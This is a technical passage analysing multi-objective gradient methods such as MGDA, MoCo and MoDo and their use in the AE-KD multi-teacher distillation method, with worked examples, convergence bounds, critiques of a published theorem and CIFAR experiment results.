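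This can happen even when the Jacobian is not extreme. If the layer multiplies θ₂ by s instead of 3, the inner product with g₁ is 3 − s², so L₁ rises once s exceeds about 1.73. The weights are guaranteed to match the exact ones only when Jᵀ stretches all directions equally, and nothing in ordinary training keeps it close to that. At least one loss still falls at every small enough step, because the λ-weighted average of the inner products ⟨gₘ, d⟩ is |d|². But plain averaging gives the same guarantee, so it is little reason to compute the weights.

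Navon and colleagues reached a similar diagnosis from experiments in *Multi-Task Learning as a Bargaining Game* (2022). Their aggregation rule also depends on inner products between gradients. Computing these at the representation layer made training about six times faster on QM9, a dataset of molecular properties, but the average shortfall against networks trained on one task each rose from 62.0% to 179.2%. They explain that the inner products at the layer match those over the parameters only if JJᵀ is close to the identity matrix, which they call "a strong and restricting requirement". Together with the CelebA results, this suggests that the damage depends heavily on the network, the data and the rule.

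The guarantee can still hold when the problem is split up. *Multilingual Fine-Tuning via Localized Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2026) divides the parameters into blocks and applies the minimum-norm rule to each block separately. Within each block, the inner product of every objective's gradient with the update is at least the update's squared length. Adding these inequalities over the blocks gives ⟨gₘ, d⟩ ≥ |d|² for the whole vector, as with MGDA.

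This version can stop too early, though. Take g₁ = (1, 2) and g₂ = (−1, −1), with each entry as its own block. In both blocks the two gradients have opposite signs, so some weighted average of them is zero and the method makes no update. Yet the vector (−1.5, 1) has an inner product of 0.5 with both gradients, so a common descent direction exists. The two blocks are stationary under different weights, but Pareto stationarity requires the same weights in every block. The method also still computes a separate gradient for each objective, which the shared layer was meant to avoid.

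### How noise biases the weights

Training normally computes gradients on a mini-batch, a small random sample of the data. A mini-batch gradient is noisy but unbiased, meaning that its average over all possible batches equals the full gradient. If the weights used to combine the gradients are fixed, the combined gradient is also unbiased because it is a linear function of the individual gradients.

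MGDA computes its weights from the gradients. Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2022) note in *Mitigating Gradient Bias in Multi-objective Learning* that, for two objectives, the closed form for the weights has gradients in both the numerator and the denominator. Averaging such a ratio over batches does not generally give the ratio computed from the full gradients. The weights also come from the same batch as the gradients they multiply, so the errors in the two are correlated.

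The effect occurs even with a single parameter. Suppose g₁ is 3 on half the batches and −1 on the other half, so its average is 1, while g₂ is always 1. The exact combined gradient is 1. The shortest weighted average is 1 when g₁ is 3 and 0 when g₁ is −1, so the average update is 0.5, half the correct length.

Noise can also reverse the direction. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Convergence of Stochastic Multi-Objective Gradient Manipulation and Beyond*, construct two convex losses whose averages are (x + 3)² + y² + 8 and (x − 3)² + y² + 8, with x kept between −1 and 1 and y at or above 0. The Pareto optimal points all have y = 0, so training should move down. Each evaluation of a loss draws one of two equally likely versions, A or B. With separate draws for the two losses, four cases are equally likely at the point (0, 0.4):

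| Versions drawn | g₁ | g₂ | Shortest weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and A | (2, −3.2) | (−2, −3.2) | (0, −3.2) |
| A and B | (2, −3.2) | (−10, 4.8) | (−0.86, −1.29) |
| B and A | (10, 4.8) | (−2, −3.2) | (0.86, −1.29) |
| B and B | (10, 4.8) | (−10, 4.8) | (0, 4.8) |
| Average over the cases | (6, 0.8) | (−6, 0.8) | (0, −0.25) |

Applying the exact rule to the average gradients gives d = (0, 0.8). The average of the four noisy results points the opposite way, so the expected step moves up and raises both losses. Zhou and colleagues prove that MGDA and two other aggregation rules, PCGrad and CAGrad, fail to converge to a Pareto optimal point on a problem of this kind.

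The reversal here depends on drawing the version of each loss separately. If one draw decided the version of both losses, only the cases (A, A) and (B, B) would occur, and their average is (0, 0.8), the exact answer. In distillation, all the teachers' losses come from the same images, which may reduce the problem but does not remove it, since the one-parameter example is biased even without separate draws.

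The danger also depends on how far training has progressed. Let gₘ be the true gradient and gₘ + eₘ the mini-batch one. The minimum-norm rule guarantees that ⟨gₘ + eₘ, d⟩ ≥ |d|², and so

⟨gₘ, d⟩ ≥ |d|² − ⟨eₘ, d⟩ ≥ |d| (|d| − |eₘ|)

A small enough step therefore still lowers every true loss whenever d is longer than each of the errors. Near a Pareto stationary point, the exact d shrinks towards zero while the noise stays the same size, so the guarantee no longer holds.

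### Growing batches

The most direct remedy is to reduce the noise. In *The stochastic multi-gradient algorithm for multi-objective optimization* (2019), Liu and Vicente keep the minimum-norm rule but increase the batch size in proportion to the number of steps taken. Their convergence proof covers only convex losses. It also assumes that the weights are Lipschitz, meaning they change by at most a constant times the change in the gradients. Zhou and colleagues prove that this assumption is false in general.

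An example from Huang and Chen shows how badly it can fail. Let g₂ = (1, 0) and g₁ = (0.99, 0.0995), rounded. The shortest weighted average is g₁ itself. If the first entry of g₁ rises from 0.99 to 1, the shortest weighted average becomes g₂, so a change of 0.01 moves all the weight from one objective to the other. The combined gradient d moves by 0.1, ten times as far as g₁ did, and this ratio grows without limit as the two gradients approach each other. This matters less in practice because, with two objectives, d always lies between g₁ and g₂, so when they nearly coincide even a complete shift in the weights barely changes the update.

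Chen (2026), in *Improved Convergence Rates for Stochastic Multi-Gradient Descent which Close the Gap*, found a way around the assumption. The direction of d is unstable, but its length never changes by more than the gradients do. This is enough to show that, with a small constant step size η, the squared distance from Pareto stationarity, averaged over T steps, is at most

8F₀ / (ηT) + (4 + 2M)σ² × (average of 1/batch size)

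F₀ is how far one of the losses starts above its lowest possible value, and σ² bounds the variance of a single-example gradient. The noise term does not vanish if the batch size is fixed, but if the batch size grows linearly, the whole bound shrinks roughly as 1/T. The best earlier bound for this method shrank as T^(−1/4). ChatGPT produced the initial proof strategy while Chen was preparing homework solutions for a course, and Chen then checked and reorganised the argument.

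The number of steps understates how much computation the method needs, because later steps use larger batches. If batch size grows linearly, T steps use a number of examples proportional to T². Reducing the squared measure to ε² takes about ε⁻² steps and therefore about ε⁻⁴ examples, ignoring logarithms.

Huang and Chen propose MoRe, which uses MGDA while the gradients are well separated and switches to fixed weights when they nearly coincide. They tested it on Office-Home, a set of images in four styles, and measured the average accuracy loss relative to separately trained networks. MoRe lost 1.9% with growing batches and 3.1% with a fixed batch size. MGDA on mini-batches lost 4.4%, and fixed equal weights lost 4.6%. The version they call deterministic MGDA lost the most, 7.4%, so bias in the weights cannot be the main reason for MGDA's poor results on Office-Home.

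### Averaging over past steps

Growing batches are awkward to use, and they may be impractical in reinforcement learning, where each example requires running the system again. Zhou and colleagues instead average the weights. At each step they compute new MGDA weights from the current batch but move the weights in use only part of the way towards them. The weights then depend mostly on earlier batches, which reduces their correlation with the current noise. They prove that this restores convergence, and in their experiments its advantage grew as the batches got smaller.

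*PSMGD* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2024) saves backward passes in another way, by recomputing the weights only every R steps. The steps in between reuse the last weights, so each needs only one backward pass, on the weighted loss. With 40 objectives and R = 4, four steps take 40 + 3 = 43 backward passes instead of 160. The reused weights don't guarantee common descent at the new point. The method relies on the weights changing little over short intervals, which Xu and colleagues checked on a small test problem and on deep networks.

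Fernando and colleagues average the gradients themselves. Their method, MoCo, keeps a tracked gradient yₘ for each objective and moves it a fraction β of the way towards each new mini-batch gradient. With Y for the matrix whose columns are the tracked gradients, the updates are

λ ← Π(λ − γ(YᵀY + ρI)λ)

θ ← θ − ηYλ

Π returns the nearest list of weights that are non-negative and add up to 1. YᵀYλ is the derivative of ½|Yλ|² with respect to λ, so the weights take one small step of size γ towards the minimum-norm solution instead of moving straight to it. The small constant ρ pushes the weights towards equal values and makes the solution unique. As training converges, the tracked gradients approach the true ones and the bias shrinks. MoCo needs extra memory because each yₘ has as many entries as θ. With ten teachers and a student of ten million parameters, it stores 100 million extra numbers.

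MoCo converges with a fixed batch size and without convexity, but its speed depends on the other assumptions. Under the weakest assumptions that Fernando and colleagues consider, their bound on the squared stationarity measure shrinks as T to the power −1/12, where T is the number of steps, so halving the bound takes 4,096 times as many steps. If the losses stay bounded during training, halving it can take only four times as many.

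The experimental evidence is less decisive than the headline figures. On Cityscapes street scenes, MoCo performed on average 9.9% worse than separately trained networks, compared with 44.1% for MGDA. But MoCo ran on an attention-based network that the MGDA entry apparently did not use, so the gap cannot all be due to bias. A cleaner comparison, on ten simulated robot tasks, tested CAGrad with and without MoCo's tracking. The success rate was 0.86 with tracking and 0.83 without, a difference well within the noise given standard errors of 0.022 and 0.045.

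### Two independent samples

The bias enters through the inner products that determine the weights, and seeing how it does so helps to remove it without storing old gradients. The squared length of a noisy gradient computed on a single batch is, on average, the true squared length plus the variance. In the one-parameter example, g₁² is 9 or 1, which averages to 5, although the true value is 1. The calculation therefore overstates the length of noisy gradients and tends to give their objectives too little weight.

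Using two independent batches solves this problem. The product of two separate draws of g₁ is 9, −3, −3 or 1 with equal probability, and the average is 1, which is the correct value. *Three-Way Trade-Off in Multi-Objective Learning* (Chen, Fernando and colleagues, 2023) uses this in its method MoDo (multi-objective gradient with double sampling), which updates the weights as MoCo does but replaces YᵀY with the product of gradient matrices from two independent samples. Each single product is still very noisy, so γ has to be small enough for the weight updates to average out the noise over many steps.

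SDMGrad, which Xiao, Ban and Ji introduced in *Direction-oriented Multi-objective Learning* (2023), uses the same double sampling and adds a pull towards a target direction g₀, such as the average gradient. The update is

d = Σₘ λₘgₘ + c g₀

where c sets the strength of the pull and the weights minimise the length of the whole expression. The term c g₀ has fixed weights, so mini-batch noise does not bias it. With a large c the method approaches plain averaging. With a small c the effect can be surprisingly slight. If the gradients are (2, 0) and (−1, 1) and g₀ is their average, the λₘ adjust to cancel the pull, and d keeps MGDA's direction exactly until c reaches 4. At that point the first weight hits zero, and only a stronger pull turns the update towards the average.

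### How many examples the guarantees need

The analyses of MoCo, MoDo and SDMGrad all assume that gradients are bounded and change at a limited rate as the parameters move. In *MGDA Converges under Generalized Smoothness, Provably* (2024), Zhang, Xiao and colleagues replace these assumptions with a weaker one that allows a loss's curvature to grow with the length of its gradient. Earlier researchers had observed such growth when training language models and transformers, and Zhang and colleagues observed it on Cityscapes.

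Zhang and colleagues seek a point within ε of Pareto stationarity and updates within ε of the exact MGDA direction. If the updates need to be that close only on average over training, about ε⁻² examples are enough with exact gradients and ε⁻⁴ with double sampling. If every update must be that close, the figures rise to ε⁻¹¹ and ε⁻¹⁷. With sampled gradients, halving ε therefore takes 16 times as many examples for the average guarantee and about 131,000 times as many for the guarantee at every step. Under the stronger assumptions, they report that the guarantee at every step takes ε⁻¹² examples for MoDo and SDMGrad and ε⁻²⁴ for MoCo. These are worst-case bounds and real training may need far fewer examples, but the bounds are too large to make proving conflict avoidance at every step practical.

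Zhang and colleagues also analyse a variant that cuts the number of backward passes without moving to a shared layer. To adjust the weights, the method needs only the inner products ⟨gₘ, d⟩, and Taylor's formula gives these approximately as

(Lₘ(θ) − Lₘ(θ − ηd)) / η

It is therefore enough to evaluate the losses before and after a step, and one backward pass on the weighted loss gives d. The paper proves that this variant has the same guarantee as the full method.

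### Optimization, generalization and conflict avoidance

Following MGDA's direction closely may not be worth the effort if the aim is to do well on new data. Chen, Fernando and colleagues split a network's distance from Pareto stationarity on new data into an optimization error, which is the distance on the training data, and a generalization error, which is the difference between the distances on new and training data. They also measure a conflict-avoidance distance, which is how far the expected update is from MGDA's exact one.

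In MoDo the step size γ of the weights connects all three. At γ = 0 the weights are fixed, and at large γ the method behaves like MGDA. For non-convex losses, with T steps, n training examples and ρ = 0, the bounds are as follows, leaving out constants:

| Quantity | Bound |
|---|---|
| Optimization error | 1/√(ηT) + √η + √γ |
| Generalization error | √(T/n) |
| Conflict-avoidance distance (squared, averaged over steps) | 1/(γT) + √(η/γ) + γ |

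More steps reduce the optimization error but increase the generalization error, as in ordinary training. Avoiding conflict also requires a small √(η/γ), so the weights must move much faster than the parameters, but a larger γ raises the optimization error.

Setting η = γ = 1/√T and T = n^(2/3) gives an error on new data of order n^(−1/6). But √(η/γ) is then 1, so the bound no longer shows that the updates approach MGDA's direction. Increasing γ to T^(−1/4), with a suitable T, reduces the conflict-avoidance distance, but both this distance and the error on new data then shrink only as n^(−1/10). With a million times more data, the bound on the error falls by a factor of 10 in the first setting and about 4 in the second. For strongly convex losses, conflict avoidance slows the rate more, from n^(−1/2) with almost fixed weights to n^(−1/6).

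In a two-parameter example from the same paper, MGDA reached the Pareto front of the training losses from every starting point, while optimization with fixed weights got stuck from some of them. But a point that MGDA reached could do worse on new data than the solution found with fixed weights, even though that solution was worse on the training losses.

The trade-off is between upper bounds, and a sharper analysis could still shrink it. Only the bound on the algorithm's stability, from which the generalization term follows, has a matching lower bound. Chen's 2026 proof improved the optimization bound for MGDA with growing batches from T^(−1/4) to about 1/T without changing the algorithm, so the bounds for MoDo may also be improvable.

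## How Agree to Disagree weights its teachers

AE-KD takes both shortcuts, using gradients at the student's logits and computing them on mini-batches. It also changes the minimum-norm rule. MGDA looks for an update that lowers every teacher's loss, even when a teacher is wrong. Du and colleagues consider this too strict for an ensemble that may contain weak or noisy teachers, so they allow updates that don't lower some teachers' losses, but add a penalty for this.

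### The price and the cap

In the problem behind MGDA, every gradient's inner product with d must be at least t. AE-KD gives each teacher m a slack variable ξₘ, the amount by which its inner product may fall short of t, and charges C for each unit of slack:

maximise t − C Σₘ ξₘ − ½|d|², subject to ⟨gₘ, d⟩ ≥ t − ξₘ and ξₘ ≥ 0 for every m

Here gₘ is the gradient of the distillation loss for teacher m. The Lagrangian needs two multipliers per teacher, λₘ for the first constraint and μₘ for the second:

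t − C Σₘ ξₘ − ½|d|² + Σₘ λₘ(⟨gₘ, d⟩ − t + ξₘ) + Σₘ μₘξₘ

Setting its derivatives to zero gives three conditions:

- for d: d = Σₘ λₘgₘ
- for t: Σₘ λₘ = 1
- for each ξₘ: λₘ + μₘ = C

The first two also hold for MGDA. The third is new, and because μₘ cannot be negative, it means that no weight exceeds C. Substituting the three conditions back removes t and the slack variables and leaves the dual:

minimise over λ: ½|λ₁g₁ + … + λ_M g_M|², with 0 ≤ λₘ ≤ C for every m and the λₘ adding up to 1

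This is the minimum-norm problem with a cap on each weight. The cap equals the penalty coefficient on slack in the first problem.

With C = 1 the cap has no effect, because weights that add up to 1 cannot exceed 1, and AE-KD is plain MGDA. With C = 1/M every weight must equal 1/M, which gives the plain average (the baseline AVER). If C is below 1/M, there is no solution, because the weights cannot add up to 1. For C between 1/M and 1, at least 1/C teachers must have nonzero weight. The code released by Du and colleagues sets C to 0.6 by default. With two teachers, this keeps each weight between 0.4 and 0.6, but with 25 teachers, two of them can still receive all the weight.

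### Which teachers can lose

At the solution, each multiplier times the slack left in its constraint is zero. Du and colleagues use these conditions in their proof, and they sort the teachers by weight:

| Weight λₘ | Slack ξₘ | Inner product ⟨gₘ, d⟩ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | t or more |
| Between 0 and C | 0 | exactly t |
| C | 0 or more | t or less |

Only a teacher at the cap can have slack, so any teacher whose loss rises has the largest weight allowed. A teacher opposed to the rest needs a large weight to keep its loss from rising. MGDA would increase the weight until the loss stopped rising, but the cap prevents that. The paper describes the student as taking supervision from the helpful teachers, which is easy to misread as saying that the rule sets such a teacher aside.

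The weighted average of the inner products is |d|², as before, so t = |d|² + C Σₘ ξₘ. This is positive unless d is zero, so only teachers at the cap can have a negative inner product. If n losses rise, their teachers have a total weight of nC, which cannot exceed 1. It also cannot equal 1, because their negative inner products would then have to average |d|², which is positive. Fewer than 1/C losses can therefore rise to first order. With C = 0.6, at most one can rise, whether there are 5 teachers or 25.

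A low cap C does not guarantee that most teacher losses decrease, although Du and colleagues write that they do for any C strictly between 1/M and 1. For example, with a single parameter and C = 0.25, five teachers might have gradients −1, −1, −1, 10 and 10. The first three can take at most 0.75 of the weight, so the other 0.25 goes to the last two, and d = 2.5 − 0.75 = 1.75. A step along −d then raises three of the five losses.

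### The average of the worst-served teachers

The slack variables have another reading, which shows more clearly what AE-KD maximises. For a fixed d, sort the inner products from smallest to largest and call them a₁, a₂, …, a_M. The cheapest slack that satisfies the constraint for teacher m is max(0, t − aₘ), so the expression to maximise becomes

t − C Σₘ max(0, t − aₘ) − ½|d|²

Raising t by a small amount adds that amount to the first term and subtracts C times that amount for every teacher whose inner product is below t. If C = 1/k for a whole number k, raising t pays until k teachers are below it. At that point the first two terms equal

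t − (1/k)((t − a₁) + … + (t − a_k)) = (a₁ + … + a_k)/k

AE-KD thus maximises the average gain of the k teachers that gain least, minus the usual penalty on the length of d. Setting k = 1 gives MGDA, and k = M gives the plain average. If the cap is not of the form 1/k, the average is weighted unevenly. With C = 0.6, the teacher that gains least gets weight 0.6 and the next gets 0.4.

Financial analysts call such an average over the worst cases conditional value-at-risk, and use it to measure how much a portfolio loses in, say, the worst 5% of outcomes. Hu and colleagues derived a method called capped MGDA from this measure in 2026. Its cap is C = 1/(εM), where ε is the fraction of objectives in the average. Du and colleagues had already published an equivalent problem for AE-KD in 2020. Replacing each slack variable in AE-KD's problem with its optimal value gives the capped MGDA problem exactly,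 and the two duals are the same quadratic programme. Hu and colleagues do not cite the 2020 paper. They call their method new and write that, to their knowledge, nobody had explored risk measures of this kind in multi-objective optimization.

The link to risk measures appears to be new, and it is useful for choosing C. With five teachers, C = 0.6 corresponds to the worst-served third of the ensemble. With 25 teachers, the same C corresponds to the worst-served fifteenth, so keeping C fixed while adding teachers moves the method closer to MGDA. The method reduces to the plain average only at ε = 1, not once ε reaches 1 − 1/M, as Hu and colleagues write. With five objectives and ε = 0.8, the cap is 0.25, so the method averages the four smallest gains and leaves out the largest.

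The earlier projection proof also applies to AE-KD, because the allowed weighted averages form a convex set and d is its shortest vector. Therefore ⟨p, d⟩ ≥ |d|² for every allowed average p. A single gradient is an allowed average only when C = 1, so individual losses can rise under a lower cap. When C = 1/k, the average of any k gradients is allowed, so if d is nonzero, a small enough step lowers the average loss of every group of k teachers.

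Equal weights are allowed under every cap, so such a step also lowers the plain average of all the teachers' losses, which is what AVER minimises. Applying the smoothness argument for MGDA to this average instead of the sum shows that the smallest |d| over T steps shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T. Hu and colleagues obtain the same rate from a general theorem, which assumes exact gradients over all the parameters and so does not cover AE-KD's two shortcuts.

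### Matching the student's own output

At the student's logits, the gradient for teacher m is (pˢ − pₘ)/T, where pˢ and pₘ are the softened outputs of the student and the teacher. Since the weights add up to 1, the student's part comes out of the sum:

Σₘ λₘ(pˢ − pₘ)/T = (pˢ − Σₘ λₘpₘ)/T

The capped problem becomes

minimise over λ: |pˢ − Σₘ λₘpₘ|² / (2T²), with 0 ≤ λₘ ≤ C and the λₘ adding up to 1

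AE-KD's weights therefore bring the teachers' mixed output as close to the student's current output as the constraints on the weights allow. Du and colleagues describe this as the teachers aligning their outputs with the student's before they teach it. As with equal weights, training on the weighted losses is the same as training on a single target, which here is the mixture Σₘ λₘpₘ.

Suppose that on one image with three possible classes, at T = 1, the student outputs (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), teacher A outputs (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) and teacher B outputs (0.55, 0.25, 0.20). The gradients are

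g_A = (−0.4, 0.25, 0.15) and g_B = (−0.05, 0.05, 0)

Their squared lengths are 0.245 and 0.005, and their inner product is 0.0325. The closed form for two objectives gives A a weight of

(0.005 − 0.0325) / (0.245 + 0.005 − 2 × 0.0325) = −0.0275 / 0.185 ≈ −0.15

A weight cannot be negative, so with C = 1 A gets zero and B gets everything. The squared length increases as A's weight rises from there, so a lower cap gives A the smallest weight that the cap allows:

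| Cap | Weight of A | Weight of B | Target for the student | Length of d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C = 1 (MGDA) | 0 | 1 | (0.55, 0.25, 0.20) | 0.07 |
| C = 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | (0.69, 0.17, 0.14) | 0.24 |
| C = 0.5 (plain average) | 0.5 | 0.5 | (0.725, 0.15, 0.125) | 0.28 |

With C = 1, all the weight goes to B, the teacher the student already nearly matches, and the update is a quarter as long as under the plain average. The two gradients do not conflict. The plain average has inner products of 0.139 with g_A and 0.019 with g_B, compared with 0.033 and 0.005 for MGDA, so at the same step size it lowers both losses about four times as fast. MGDA prevents A from dominating the update, but A is the teacher from which the student has the most to learn.

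The cap has to be part of the minimisation. Clipping MGDA's weights afterwards would reduce B's weight from 1 to 0.6 and leave A's at 0, and rescaling the weights to add up to 1 would return B's to 1.

The update can also vanish. With C = 1, d = 0 if some weighted average of the teachers' outputs equals the student's output. For example, if one teacher outputs (0.9, 0.05, 0.05), another outputs (0.1, 0.85, 0.05), and the student outputs (0.3, 0.65, 0.05), weights of 0.25 and 0.75 reproduce the student's output, so the teachers supply no training signal. This is correct in terms of Pareto optimality, because any change in the student's output would worsen its match with at least one teacher. But if the first class is the right one, the student stays at 30% when the plain average would pull it towards 50%. With C = 0.6, the nearest allowed mixture is (0.42, 0.53, 0.05), so the update still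 pulls the student towards the first class.

Lowering the cap C never makes d shorter, because it only removes possible mixtures. Since the correct labels enter the total loss with a fixed weight, C also affects how strongly the teachers count relative to the labels. Part of any performance difference between AE-KD and AVER may come from this change in balance rather than from the choice among teachers.

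### Feature maps

Some distillation methods also train the student to imitate a teacher's inner layers. Du and colleagues use the approach of FitNets, in which a small trainable function rₘ, called a regressor, converts the student's feature map Z to the format of teacher m's feature map Zₘ. The loss is half the squared distance between rₘ(Z) and Zₘ. Assuming that all the feature maps have the same size, the paper gives the weight problem as

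minimise over λ: ½|Z − Σₘ λₘZₘ|², with the same constraints on λ

This has the same form as the logit version, but equal sizes are not enough to justify it, because the formula leaves out each teacher's regressor. For a linear regressor with matrix Rₘ, the gradient at Z is Rₘᵀ(RₘZ − Zₘ), which equals Z − Zₘ if Rₘ is the identity but not in general. For example, if the student's feature is 1, the teacher's is 3 and the regressor multiplies by 3, the loss and its gradient are both zero, but the simplified formula gives a gradient of 1 − 3 = −2.

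The difference matters because separately trained networks need not encode the same thing in the same unit or on the same scale. Probabilities for the same classes can be averaged across teachers, but an average of raw feature maps may be meaningless. A program can avoid the simplification by backpropagating each loss through its regressor to Z and using the resulting gradients in the capped problem, but the result can then no longer be interpreted as a mixture close to the student's own features.

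### One batch at a time

Du and colleagues compute a new update direction for every mini-batch. In the logit version, each training step runs as follows:

1. Run the student and all M teachers on the images in the batch and soften their outputs at temperature T.
2. For each teacher, subtract its outputs from the student's and join the differences for all the images into one long vector.
3. Compute the inner products between these M vectors and solve the capped problem for λ.
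4. Add the losses for the M teachers with weights λₘ, multiply the sum by a fixed coefficient, and add the ordinary loss on the correct labels.
5. Backpropagate the total through the student once, treating the λₘ as constants, and update the parameters.

Calculating the weights adds little computation, since with 64 images and 100 classes each vector in step 2 has only 6,400 entries. Most of the extra computation for several teachers comes from running them, which AVER must also do.

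For step 3, Agree to Disagree suggests an off-the-shelf solver for one-class support vector machines. These are outlier detectors that separate most of a set of points, here the teachers' gradients, from the origin and let a few fall on the wrong side. Such solvers usually take a parameter ν instead of a cap. In the machine-learning library ferrolearn, for example, the cap for n points is 1/(nν), so AE-KD's cap corresponds to ν = 1/(CM), the same fraction as ε in conditional value-at-risk. The Frank-Wolfe solver also works if each step moves towards the weights that give C to the objective that gains least, C to the next, and so on until the total reaches 1, instead of towards the first objective alone.

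The steps above set one weight per teacher for the whole batch. The formula in the paper has no index for images, so it could also mean a separate set of weights for each image. *Improving Ensemble Distillation With Weight Averaging and Diversifying Perturbation* (2022), a later paper that tested AE-KD as a baseline with C = 0.6 throughout, writes the weight problem for a single image.

A single set of weights per batch cannot favour one teacher on animals and another on vehicles. But it makes a vanishing signal much less likely, because the same weights would have to reproduce the student's output on every image. With five teachers, 64 images and 10 classes, four free weights would have to satisfy 576 equations. With separate weights for each image, the signal vanishes on every image where some allowed mixture of the teachers' outputs equals the student's output.

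### Where Theorem 1 fails

Du and colleagues state two properties of the update in their Theorem 1. The first is that d = 0 at every Pareto stationary point. This holds for MGDA but not under a lower cap. Suppose that there is one parameter, three teachers have gradients 1, 1 and −0.2, and C = 0.5. The point is Pareto stationary, because weights of 1/12, 1/12 and 5/6 give an average of zero. But the cap limits the third weight to 0.5, so the shortest allowed average is

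d = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−0.2) = 0.4

A step along −d lowers the first two losses and raises the third.

The proof in Du and colleagues' supplement assumes that d = 0 and concludes that the point is Pareto stationary. This is the converse of the stated claim, and it is true, because weights that satisfy the cap are still valid weights. So AE-KD stops only at Pareto stationary points, but it does not stop at every one.

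The second property is a lower bound on each inner product:

⟨gₘ, d⟩ ≥ |d|² + C Σⱼ ξⱼ − ξₘ

This is correct for the exact gradients. In the example, the third teacher's slack is 0.48, and the bound gives 0.16 + 0.24 − 0.48 = −0.08, which equals its inner product with d. Agree to Disagree also states that the bound holds for gradients at a shared layer if the Jacobian has full rank. It relies here on Sener and Koltun's theorem, whose descent claim is false even without a cap.

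Losing the first property is not necessarily a defect. In the earlier example with L₁ = x² and L₂ = (y − 1)², MGDA stops at x = 0, y = 5. With C = 0.6, the second objective keeps a weight of at least 0.4, so d = 0.4 × (0, 8) = (0, 3.2), and training continues to lower L₂.

The cap also limits which trade-offs training can end at. In the earlier example, where the losses are half the squared distances from (0, 0) and (4, 0), MGDA could end anywhere between those points. With C = 0.6, the weights stay between 0.4 and 0.6, so training can end only between (1.6, 0) and (2.4, 0). From (1, 3), training moves straight to (1.6, 0), where the losses are 1.28 and 2.88, compared with 0.5 and 4.5 at MGDA's endpoint. Near the end of this path L₁ rises slightly, from 1.23 to 1.28, whereas under MGDA it would not have risen.

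### The label loss

The theorem also covers only part of the update, because the student learns from the correct labels as well. If g₀ is the gradient of the label loss and a is the fixed coefficient on the distillation loss, the whole update is g₀ + a d. The code released by Du and colleagues uses a = 0.9 by default. The method chooses the teachers' weights without using g₀, so the label loss is not guaranteed to fall.

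In an example with one image, two classes and T = 1, the student gives the right class a probability of 0.9, and every teacher gives it 0.2. With the right class listed first, g₀ = (−0.1, 0.1) and d = (0.7, −0.7), so the whole update is (0.53, −0.53). Taking a step that subtracts this update lowers the student's logit for the right class and raises the label loss.

The label loss can also cancel the guarantee for the teachers. If the student gives the right class 0.5 and every teacher gives it 0.4, then g₀ = (−0.5, 0.5) and d = (0.1, −0.1). The whole update is (−0.41, 0.41), which raises every teacher's loss, even with C = 1. An obvious remedy is to treat the label loss as another objective. Hayder, Cheraghian and colleagues (2025), in *MoKD*, identify conflict and dominance between the label and distillation gradients as the two main gradient problems in distillation.

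### Weak teachers

Reviewer 2 of Du and colleagues' NeurIPS submission questioned the paper's motivation, asking why the method should treat weak teachers as equals of strong ones in gradient space. Intuitively, the student should follow the more accurate teachers and keep away from the less accurate ones.

Du and colleagues answered that, because of the cap C, the update doesn't have to lower every teacher's loss and so doesn't have to accommodate the weak teachers. They said that solving the capped problem finds better weights automatically. The reviewer wrote that this partially resolved the concerns, and then raised the score.

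The reply is right that the update can leave a teacher behind, but the method doesn't ensure that this teacher is a weak one. The capped problem contains only the outputs of the student and the teachers, not the correct labels or any measure of the teachers' accuracy. In the example with teachers A and B, the weights are the same whether the correct class is the first, which would make A the better teacher, or the second, which would make A confidently wrong.

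The cap cannot push a weak teacher's weight below its share in the plain average either, since C is never less than 1/M. It can only stop a weight from rising too far above that share. Suppose that two teachers give the right class, "cat", a probability of 0.9 and a third gives it 0.3. The only other class is "dog". The student starts at 0.4 and trains on this image with the teachers' losses alone, at T = 1:

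| Cap | Third teacher's weight at the end | Student's final probability for "cat" |
|---|---|---|
| C = 1/3 (plain average) | 0.33 | 0.70 |
| C = 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.66 |
| C = 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| C = 1 (MGDA) | 0.83 | 0.40 |

Every cap above 1/3 gives the wrong teacher more influence than it has under AVER, and with C = 1 the student does not move. A student that starts above 0.9, however, ends at 0.9 with C = 0.6 or C = 1, because the two good teachers are then the nearest and can together receive all the weight. AVER brings the same student down to 0.70.

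If the right class is "dog", AE-KD does better than AVER on the same numbers, because only the third teacher is right. A student that starts at 0.4 for "cat" ends with a probability of 0.46 for "dog" under AE-KD with C = 0.6, compared with 0.30 under AVER. Giving a dissenting teacher extra weight therefore helps the student if that teacher is right, but hurts it otherwise.

A useless teacher can receive the most weight. At the start of training, the student gives every class about the same probability. A teacher that has learned nothing does the same, so its gradient is close to zero. It would receive nearly all the weight with C = 1. With five teachers and C = 0.6, it would receive 0.6 if the other four broadly agree, which is three times its share under AVER. The effect should fade as the student learns from the labels and its predictions move away from that teacher's, but early in training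 the rule gives more weight to unconfident teachers for the same reason that it gave more to B than to A.

*Multi-Teacher Knowledge Distillation with Reinforcement Learning for Visual Recognition* (2025) separates methods that weight teachers by their performance from those that use the gap between teacher and student, and places AE-KD in the second group. Kenfack, Aïvodji and Ebrahimi Kahou (2024), in *Adaptive Group Robust Ensemble Knowledge Distillation*, describe it as a weighting scheme that needs no labels. They studied students that do much worse on some subgroups of the data, such as photographs of landbirds over water when most landbirds in the training set appear over land, and found that AE-KD could not effectively close the gap between subgroups. This is to be expected, because teachers that all rely on the background give similar gradients, and no weighting of those gradients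 can teach the student not to rely on it.

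## What the Agree to Disagree experiments found

In 2020 Du and colleagues tested AE-KD on image classification and compared it each time with AVER, the equal-weight baseline. Most of the tests used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain small photographs in 10 and 100 classes. Each dataset has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, so one test image accounts for 0.01 percentage points of accuracy.

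Du and colleagues trained 25 teachers on each dataset, all copies of resnet56, a convolutional network with 56 layers. Their released training script takes only a random seed, so the teachers probably differed in little else. The three students were resnet20, a shallower network of the same design; MobileNetV2, a compact network of a different design; and resnet56 itself. Each learned from ensembles of 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 teachers. On ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, up to five ResNet50 teachers taught a smaller ResNet18.

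| Student and dataset | Teachers | AVER (%) | AE-KD (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| resnet20, CIFAR-10 | 5 | 91.94 | 92.50 | +0.56 |
| resnet20, CIFAR-100 | 5 | 70.78 | 71.37 | +0.59 |
| resnet20, CIFAR-100 | 25 | 71.57 | 71.84 | +0.27 |
| MobileNetV2, CIFAR-10 | 15 | 77.96 | 80.17 | +2.21 |
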